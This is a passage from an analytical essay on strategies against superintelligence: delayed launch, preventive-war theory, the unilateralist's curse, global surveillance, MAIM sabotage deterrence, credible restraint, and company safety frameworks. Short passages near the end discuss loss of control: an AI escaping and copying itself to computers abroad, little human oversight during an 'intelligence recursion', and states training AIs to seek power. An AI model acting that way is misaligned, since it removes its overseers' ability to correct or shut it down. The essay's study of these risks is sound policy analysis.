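Bostrom does not offer the result as a policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that a full judgement would need an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never do. Even so, the paper makes it harder to treat delay as harmless. He points out that the old, the sick and the poor lose most by waiting, while the people who decide would often be healthy and comfortable. They might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, and a temporary pause would become a permanent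 ban without anyone choosing one.

Advocates of a halt can partly answer this objection by saying that stopping superintelligence does not stop medicine. MIRI's draft lets people keep existing models and allows exemptions for medical software. The best delay in Bostrom's model is also much longer if other research slows ageing. If people knew that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, waiting 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. How much a halt would harm people alive today therefore depends a good deal on what weaker AI can do for their health, which nobody knows yet.

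### War between rivals

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee the outcome should prefer to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they fight anyway is that a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to being generous later.

In his model, two states divide something worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at δ times this year's. A rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ next year. War would cost its declining rival c. The rival attacks now if

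δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the stream of yearly prizes worth 10. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 20% chance next year, and war reduces its payoff by 1. Fighting now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 on average. Fighting next year would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, so the rising state would have no reason to offer more than that. Even if the declining state got this year's entire prize, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to it, so it attacks. The rising state would gladly promise a bigger share later, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

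*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces preventive wars and preemptive attacks to the same mechanism, a shift in power too large and too fast for a bargain to hold. If a declining state's chance of winning fell only from 70% to 66%, concessions this year would be enough to keep the peace. A gradual spread of AI through the economy would give a declining state little reason to attack, whereas a sudden jump to superintelligence is close to the worst case.

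If the cost of the war exceeded 6 in the example, the declining state would rather have one good year and then lose everything than fight. Nuclear weapons can easily make a war that bad. But a state that expected its rival to destroy it after the shift would count that loss as well, and might accept a much worse war to avoid it.

All this assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in a 2014 article, *Known Unknowns*. They found that peace holds when a military build-up is fully visible, because the threat of attack discourages the build-up. When a state can build in secret, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. They also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are building nothing.

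This follows from the same numbers. Peace is worth about 7 to the rival if the rising state has no secret project and about 1.6 if it does. Since war is worth 6, the rival does best to attack once it thinks there is a 19% chance of a secret project. At that threshold, about four out of five of the states it attacked would have no such project. If war cost half as much, a 10% suspicion would be enough.

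AI makes this problem worse. Governments can count missiles, but, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same project and reach different conclusions about who was ahead.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the most direct study of the risk of preventive war. It lists the conditions that make such a war more or less likely and applies them to three scenarios for AGI. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose by sharing it, while a state without it would have to attack a stronger country based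 on a forecast. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could either increase the pressure on leaders to act or deter them from taking great risks while the danger is unclear.

But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war.

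Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against thinking that a country would go to war over a rival's AI. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might do the same if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous.

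Advocates of prevention need leaders to stop thinking of superintelligence as science fiction, but that disbelief is one of the main reasons to expect that nobody will strike. A leader who believes that superintelligence will overpower its makers has a reason to sign a treaty, while one who believes only that it will make its owner supreme has a reason to race or attack. Campaigners can't be sure which of these beliefs leaders will adopt.

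*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives Fearon's reasons for doubting that AGI could disarm a nuclear power: such a strike is too complex, nobody could test it in advance, and defenders could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering their weapons. In the same volume, Karl Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so they may still attack if they wrongly think a rival is about to neutralise their weapons.

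An unrestrained race carries the same risk of war, so a preventive policy should be judged by how much it raises or lowers that risk. A treaty that both superpowers trust should make each less afraid of a sudden shift in power. An attack by one state on another's data centres could start the war that the theory describes.

### False alarms and lone action

A government that acts early will sometimes be wrong about the danger, and the chance that at least one government makes this mistake rises with the number that can act alone. Suppose five governments could each bomb a suspected AI project. All of them want what is best for the world, but bombing the project would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one drops the bombs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty governments it would be 88%.

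Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N actors each independently have a probability p of wrongly thinking an action is good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This can happen even when the actors are unselfish and have no general bias towards action, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the action's value. In one of their examples, Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not, and the rabbits became a plague.

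When several actors could each take the same step alone, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) suggests that they share their evidence and reasoning. If they can't, a cautious actor can assume that its own estimate of the step's value is the most favourable in the group and discount it. In the paper's model, someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, while a member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1, the typical size of an error. An actor could also leave the decision to an institution that speaks for the whole group. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

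The same curse applies to AI developers. If a dozen companies could build a dangerous system and each has a small chance of wrongly thinking it safe, somebody will probably build it. This is one of the better arguments for prevention by agreement. The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, since a single mistaken refusal can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council veto as an example.

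MIRI's draft treaty risks both too much enforcement and too little, because one member can attack on its own judgement and either superpower can block an inspection. Scher and colleagues respond that stating when attacks are acceptable helps prevent misuse, and that an attack should stop once the threat is gone. Written conditions would rule out some bad reasons for attacking, but they would help less when a member is sincerely mistaken about the facts.

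The 41% figure also depends on the five governments erring independently. Governments share intelligence and read the same experts, so their errors would tend to coincide. That lowers the chance that at least one government errs, but when one does, the others are more likely to agree with it, so consulting them gives less protection.

There is also a case for acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Whistleblowers also act alone, and MIRI's draft relies on them. An employee who reports a secret training run can do a lot of good at little risk, and if she is wrong, an inspection can correct the mistake. A mistaken airstrike is much harder to put right, so the argument for holding back is strongest for irreversible actions.

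Even a harmless false alarm can use up the trust that a later attempt would need. Bostrom adds in his 2026 paper that a warning nobody heeds can do the same. If campaigners call for a pause and are ignored, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing them.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

A ban works only if somebody can detect violations and stop them everywhere. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explores how far such enforcement could go. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom argues that cities could hardly have survived if anyone had been able to make one at home from common materials.

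Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone forbids, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would choose destruction. The most general remedies are therefore very effective policing and very effective global governance. To illustrate such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software and human officers watch for forbidden work.

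Bostrom does not recommend the tags. He acknowledges that the same powers could entrench a tyranny, and that building the system carries a risk even if its builders don't mean to switch it on. He claims only that if a black ball is in the urn, a world without such powers is doomed once somebody draws it.

Preventing AI could also raise the risk of permanent tyranny. In a 2008 chapter called *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have tended to soften when new leaders took over or when people could see freer and richer countries elsewhere. People under a world government would have no such countries to compare theirs with. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand. That would fit Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, because it would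 drastically curtail humanity's potential. A regime that lowered the risk from AI by five percentage points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by the same amount would not lower the overall risk of existential catastrophe.

Another weakness of the urn metaphor is that it places the danger in small groups that governments fail to control. Governments themselves built the most destructive weapons that exist, and an authority strong enough to police every laboratory would control every dangerous technology it found. Supporters of the hypothesis can correctly reply that a single authority would have no rival to arm against, but it could still use those technologies to suppress its own people.

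Preventing superintelligence now would require far less surveillance than freedom tags, because training a leading model is still more like enriching uranium than like making a bomb in a kitchen. But if a home computer became enough to build a dangerous system, AI would be much closer to Bostrom's black ball. Advocates of a ban would then have to either abandon it or accept surveillance that MIRI's own authors reject.

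Much also depends on who holds the powers. Bostrom writes in the 2026 paper that if one government paused its companies but exempted its armed forces, AI work would shift to the military, with less openness and a greater risk that somebody would use it to seize power. An international ban without exemptions would avoid this, but if the ban were a mistake, no country could show it by continuing development. Letting companies race also risks concentrating power, since the winner might answer to no one. A fair comparison has to weigh the inspectors' powers against the winner's.

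### Secret projects and faster rivals

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move underground, or to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. Parties to an agreement could cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and fall into conflict. The campaign for a pause could itself convince governments that AI is a strategic prize. Bostrom presents these as possibilities and does not estimate their likelihood. Work moving underground, at least, has a precedent in the larger, secret nuclear programme that Iraq ran after its Osirak reactor was bombed.

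*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal development and a faster kind that neglects safety. If one country holds back while the other speeds up, the resulting AGI is more likely to be the riskier kind, and the cautious country is less likely to own it. The model assumes that exactly one of the countries will build AGI, so it cannot show what a successful ban would achieve. It does show why a government that doubts its rival's restraint might see its own as a sacrifice with no benefit.

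A pause can also build up the potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, which Bostrom calls an overhang. If a pause stopped large training runs for four years while algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the first run afterwards could achieve what would have taken 81 times as much computation before. AI would then advance sharply within months, and people would have no chance to get used to the systems in between. MIRI's proposed limits on research, if they worked as hoped, would cut the gain to about twofold. But avoiding an overhang this way would require more surveillance of what scientists read, write and discuss.

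Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, raises a different objection to slowing down in the 2025 volume. She thinks the uncertain period before AGI, when rivals can only guess at each other's progress, is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is the problem, because competitors under pressure skimp on safety and security. A ban without credible inspections would prolong the guessing, but inspections could satisfy both Kreps and Brundage, since they would reduce the guessing and slow the race.

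Bostrom's preferred kind of pause avoids most of these drawbacks. The leading developer would stop when it reached AGI and use its lead to take extra precautions. Nobody would have to build an enforcement system, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But leads are now only a few months long. If the United States and China were level, he suggests, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. That could help researchers who needed a few more months to fix a known fault, but it would do little for anyone who thinks the problem will take decades to solve.

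## Deterrence: threatening to act instead of acting

A ban on advanced AI imposes a burden whether or not the danger is real. A threat can be much less burdensome, because the government that makes it has to act only if the other side ignores it. Several writers on national security therefore prefer deterrence. In their version, the great powers could go on developing AI, but each would know that its rivals would wreck any project that came close to giving it power over them.

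### What a threat needs

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial convinces an adversary that it would fail, as when a country arms an ally so heavily that an invasion looks hopeless. Punishment convinces the adversary that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded, as when a country threatens an invader with economic sanctions.

As McCallion (2025) explains in *Grand Strategy*, the adversary has to believe that the defender is able and willing to carry out the threat. It also has to trust that it will be left alone if it holds back, since a country that expects an attack either way has no reason to comply. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay in which David Abecassis gives his own views and not the institute's, lists further conditions. There must be a clear line that the adversary cannot avoid crossing to get the forbidden thing. The defender must be able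 to see when someone crosses it, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the adversary hopes to gain.

A small calculation shows how these conditions depend on each other. Suppose a government is considering a dash for superintelligence that would be worth G if it succeeded. There is a chance x that a rival finds the project and stops it, doing further harm A to the country in the process. There is also a chance y that the rival attacks by mistake even if the government holds back. The government will hold back if

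(x − y)A > (1 − x)G

The left side is the extra harm it can expect from dashing, and the right side is the expected prize. The table uses G = 100 and A = 20.

| Chance that a dash is stopped | Chance of a mistaken attack | Extra harm from dashing | Expected prize | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16 | 10 | Yes |
| 90% | 50% | 8 | 10 | No |
| 80% | 10% | 14 | 20 | No |

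Raising the chance of a mistaken attack to 50% is enough to make the threat fail, because holding back no longer keeps the country safe. The size of the prize, G, matters even more. If superintelligence promised lasting control of the world, G might be 1,000, and with a 10% chance of mistaken attacks the rival would have to stop more than 98% of dashes or move from denial to punishment by threatening far greater harm.

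### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would tolerate a rival coming close to sole control of a superintelligence, or to losing control of one, so each would threaten to sabotage the other's project.

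Their main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. AI that only assists human researchers would not count.

The response would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and could end in wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down.

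Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make deterrence less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and agree in advance what each step of the escalation ladder meant. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed few people, and would avoid fortifying them, in effect keeping their own AI projects vulnerable on purpose. Inspections, eventually with help from AI, would show whether a data centre was training a dangerous model or running a chatbot.

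MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and find that MAIM lacks most of what kept the nuclear standoff stable.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable line | Progress is gradual and the line unclear |
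| Each side can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge |
| The victim knows who attacked | Cyberattacks can be hard to trace |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive |
| Retaliation is almost sure to devastate | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | An AI may escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

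Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that much of this comparison misses the point because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A nuclear power strikes back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's project while the rival is still building. They add that the saboteur need not be identified, since a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back anyway. That is true of the threat, but deterrence also requires assuring countries that they won't be attacked if they keep to the rules. A country that kept to them and suffered an untraceable attack could not tell whether its rival had broken the bargain.

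### Where the threat becomes prevention

As long as every government holds back, MAIM involves no attacks. If one pushes ahead, its rivals must either attack or reveal that they were bluffing. Hendrycks and Khoja call such an attack "preemption", but it would be preventive, with all the dangers of preventive war.

The threat is in one way easier to believe than a nuclear one, because a country that wrecks a dangerous project may get what it wanted, while a country whose cities have been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the enemy's. But that also gives it a reason to attack before anyone has crossed the line. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls an objection to MAIM that he had made with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could then block the strike.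 A rival that relies on sabotage therefore has to act early, when the evidence is poorest.

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote after the 12-day bombing campaign of 2025 but before the war of 2026, which showed how such an effort can escalate. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike China and the United States.

### Seeing the line crossed

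Jason Ross Arnold criticises MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. He argues that the two countries would often misjudge each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms and new model designs are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent considerably less than its American competitors, senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence services to follow, and it is spread across many companies and sites.

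More spying would also create problems, because agents who watch a rival's project can steal from it, and a government that expects spies has reason to feed them false information.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and sabotage it, or they miss a new model design that lets China reach superintelligence. He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

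Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. In salami slicing, a state approaches the line that would trigger a response in steps too small to justify one. Much of the danger could arrive before AI improves itself without human involvement, even though that sounds like a clear line. Suppose AI did part of the research almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work, ten times as fast if it did 90%, and 20 times as fast if it did 95%. Limited computing power would reduce these speedups in practice, but a project could still speed up enormously while people remained involved.

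Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it were faster, inspections would allow governments to agree on an earlier line. They also argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. Laws that use words like "reasonable" still restrain people, and American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. If everything else failed, a small act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

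A vague red line can deter, but poor visibility is a different problem. A state that can't see what its rival is doing may punish something that never happened, and the calculation above shows how quickly such mistakes weaken the threat.

The generals' example also weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the 2018 American nuclear policy, as a reason China might not dare to launch a cyberattack on a data centre. If vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks on the United States, they would also deter the ones MAIM relies on.

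Inspections would help with visibility, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is weak until inspections are in place. A government could instead threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but he thinks such blackmail would be unprecedented. He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place, which outsiders can see more easily. Deterrence then starts to look like a ban with force as a last resort, as in MIRI's draft agreement.

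### Whether sabotage would be enough

An attack on a training run destroys only the work done since the last good copy, because developers save copies as they go. Abecassis adds that even Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Computing hardware is spread over more sites than the centrifuges were and comes in more varieties, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. He has also watched players sabotage each other's AI projects in war games about superintelligence. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he has yet to see it stop either of them. This is weak evidence, because war games reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them, but it fits the experience with Stuxnet at Natanz.

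Bombing would have similar limits. Mazarr and his colleagues think neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

They also made a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Likewise, under the rule above, if an attack does no harm beyond ending the project, A is zero, and no threat works unless sabotage is certain to succeed. The money spent on the project would be wasted, but that is a small deterrent when the prize is dominance.

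Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in part, that AI projects are easier to damage than critics suppose. The hardware costs billions of dollars, the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and security at most AI companies is poor. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take time and money away from research.

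MAIM's proponents also say it would be useful even if a determined rival kept going. They argue that the threat would make reckless methods less attractive, and that a rival that hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim, since a policy that only slows a rival and exposes its plans has some value but gives no assurance that the dangerous project will fail.

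In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving and developers would learn to train models across scattered sites. At the efficiency gains Scher and colleagues assumed, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 after four years, perhaps too few for spy agencies to find.

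Better defences might also remove rivals' less violent options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a leading project could use its own AIs to find and fix security faults until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked. Missiles would then be the only option its rivals had left for stopping it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary. They hope it will last for some years, until governments can check each other's projects well enough for a more stable arrangement.

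### Whether governments would go through with it

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks MAIM's prediction into three claims about governments, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He puts this at about 70%.
2. If so, China will take action that sets American AI back by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%.
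3. If it does, the United States will back down and not risk a world war. He puts this at about 60% too.

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgments, but the structure lets a critic say exactly where the argument fails.

Each claim is open to doubt. Many influential people in China are sceptical that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Even if China were afraid, it might hope to steal the finished model, or it might fear retaliation. The United States might think China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing, and American politicians might not want to look weak. But the first steps of escalation are small, so China could show it was serious without starting a war.

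Belief also shapes what people are willing to do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that imagined rival projects to build AGI. How seriously participants considered options that could destabilise relations with China depended on what kind of advantage they thought the first country to build AGI would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that governments "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A leader who had never taken the idea seriously might cross a red line without knowing it existed.

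Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will understand soon enough. Intelligence agencies and military commands already have the job of spying on rivals' AI and preparing cyberattacks against it, and they need little justification to do so. Norms adapt too, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the nuclear standoff would have sounded absurd in 1930. Mazarr, though, saw no sign in 2026 that either the American or the Chinese government feared a sudden strategic defeat.

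He and his RAND colleagues worry more about what would happen if both governments did come to believe in MAIM. Each would watch the other obsessively for a moment nobody can define, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja object that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also deny that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. The danger does exist without MAIM, as Fearon's theory of preventive war suggests. But a public doctrine of sabotage could add to it, since each side would prepare attacks and have more reason to hide its work. Inspections could reverse this, so it matters a lot whether they begin before the first crisis.

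Delaney separates whether MAIM will happen from whether anyone should want it. Suppose someone values a future that the United States dominates at 100 and one it shares with China at 70, and thinks AI alignment has a 40% chance of succeeding in a race and a 70% chance after a long joint slowdown. The race is worth 40 and the slowdown 49. If MAIM also carried an 18% chance of a nuclear war that destroyed everything of value, the slowdown's advantage would almost disappear. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why two people who agree about how governments behave can still disagree about MAIM.

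### Lowering the incentive to strike

A government considers sabotage because it fears what the winner of the AI race would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could reduce that fear by committing not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries.

Such a promise is hard to make believable. One reason is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, in which a commitment that binds a country today may not bind it once AI has made it vastly stronger. Another is what they call the type-shift problem, in which a country's intentions can change because new leaders take office or because power changes the people who hold it. Rivals therefore have to trust a future government in a position no government has ever been in.

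Many ordinary signals fail for these reasons. Spending money to show good faith proves little, because a country that planned to dominate the world would spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it prepared. Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

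A deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked would give it a more direct reason to keep its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke the promise. But the deposit would have to be worth more than what the United States could gain by dominating everyone else, and sums that look enormous now might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. The United States might also be able to take the chips back by force.

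The strongest commitment would be to build AI systems that cannot or will not help overpower other countries. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Rivals would have to check every system they knew about and rule out hidden ones, and each generation of AI would have to pass the restriction on to the next. An AI that held firmly to its restrictions would also be hard to correct if its makers had chosen them badly.

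Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps for the near future. Companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution, and Congress could tighten its control over covert action and first strikes. Each step is weak by itself, and some could backfire. For example, special rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming.

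Rivals may not need complete reassurance to hold off from attacking. Suppose a government would attack only if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would use AI to crush it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance, so it attacks. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 30%, the result would be 9% and the government would wait. The argument is strongest while people still doubt that AI can give one country lasting dominance, and weakens if those doubts disappear.

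Another approach is to make a rival's success less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against the weapons that AI might give its adversaries. They took the idea from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, not to win the race or slow it.

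Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would improve its intelligence about other countries' AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all prepare its society for AI-driven attacks and accidents. He thinks this better reflects the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on striking first.

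His case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country gets a sudden advantage. He admits that a single sharp threshold could change his conclusion. Even then, resilience would be worth having against terrorists and criminals who use AI, because that danger does not depend on a sudden jump.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, because Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and protect the data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep exposed. In the earlier calculation, cutting the chance of stopping a dash from 90% to 80% was enough to make the threat fail. A rival that relied on sabotage might therefore think that a government fortifying its data centres for defensive reasons was preparing a dash.

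### Counting the threats that worked

When deterrence succeeds, the adversary does nothing. As with successful prevention, it is hard to tell whether the strategy worked, because the adversary may never have intended to act. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government would dash for superintelligence without a threat, and the threat would stop 80% of such dashes. If no dash occurs, there is only about a one in four chance that the threat prevented it.

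Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over how to count such cases. Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, examined 54 crises between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to protect another from attack. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting, and when it had local military superiority. Formal alliances were not systematically associated with success. Lebow and Stein, in *Deterrence*, replied that such data sets were not valid because it was often unclear whether the supposed attacker had meant to attack.

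Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that both sides accepted the same definition, under which deterrence succeeds when a state refrains from attacking because the defender has convinced it that the consequences would be unacceptable. This definition is difficult to apply because it requires knowing what the state would otherwise have done. A later study, *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, covers crises from 1895 to 1985 and adds compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

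Fearon's concern in the paper is that governments choose which crises to enter. Suppose 100 governments have a quarrel with some country, and 80 of them are half-hearted while 20 are determined. If the country looks strong, only the determined governments start a crisis, and 15 of them attack despite its threats, so its recorded success rate is 25%. If the country looks weak, all 100 start a crisis, 85 back down when threatened, and the same 15 attack. Its recorded success rate is now 85%, although it suffered just as many attacks. A record of crises leaves out the cases where deterrence worked best, by keeping a crisis from starting.

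It can be hard to tell whether deterrence worked even in a single war. Nye (2023) asks this question about Ukraine. Threats of sanctions did not stop Russia from invading, and Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Western countries from sending weapons. Yet those countries kept their own armies out of the fighting, perhaps partly because of the same nuclear threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja face this difficulty when they argue that vague lines can work and point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Fear of retaliation may explain this, but such an attack may also be difficult, or no capable state may have wanted to make one. MAIM would produce somewhat better evidence if governments escalated slowly. If a developer changed its plans soon after a warning or a small act of sabotage, that would be a reason to think the threat had worked, especially if inspectors could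 see the change.

### Which fear each strategy answers

Threats are a suitable response to the fear that a rival government will use AI to dominate others, because governments weigh what they might lose. Restraint eases the rival's own fear of being dominated. Neither requires anyone to believe that AI itself is dangerous, so leaders who think of superintelligence as a weapon may accept them more readily.

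Restraint offers almost no protection against people losing control of AI, because a government can't keep a promise about how it will use its AI once the AI stops obeying it. Deterrence can still help indirectly, since the threat could push developers towards slower methods and give researchers more time to work on alignment. Hendrycks and Khoja note that people would have little oversight of what the AIs were building during a recursion, so even a country's allies might want to stop it.

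MAIM could also make that problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that countries threatening one another would want AI systems that fight for their side, which may mean training them to seek power. They add that countries would probably do some of this anyway, and they cannot say whether deterrence would increase or reduce the risk overall.

The threat also works only on people who know they are taking the risk. A company might lose control of a model that its government considered harmless and that no foreign spy had noticed. Once an AI had escaped and copied itself to computers in many countries, it would have no government behind it to threaten, and bombing the data centre it came from would achieve little.

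## Monitoring: watching and acting on agreed signs

A threat cannot stop a company from losing control of a model by accident. Preventing that requires someone who is watching the model and can switch it off. Monitoring with triggers means letting AI development continue while developers and governments watch for danger signs they agreed on beforehand, and carrying out a prepared response when one appears. The case for it depends on w, the chance in the decision rule that a real danger gives a usable warning and that late action then works. Much of what its supporters propose is a way of raising w.

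### What the companies watch

The largest AI companies publish plans of this kind, which they call safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. The company tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, and compares each model with two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place during development.

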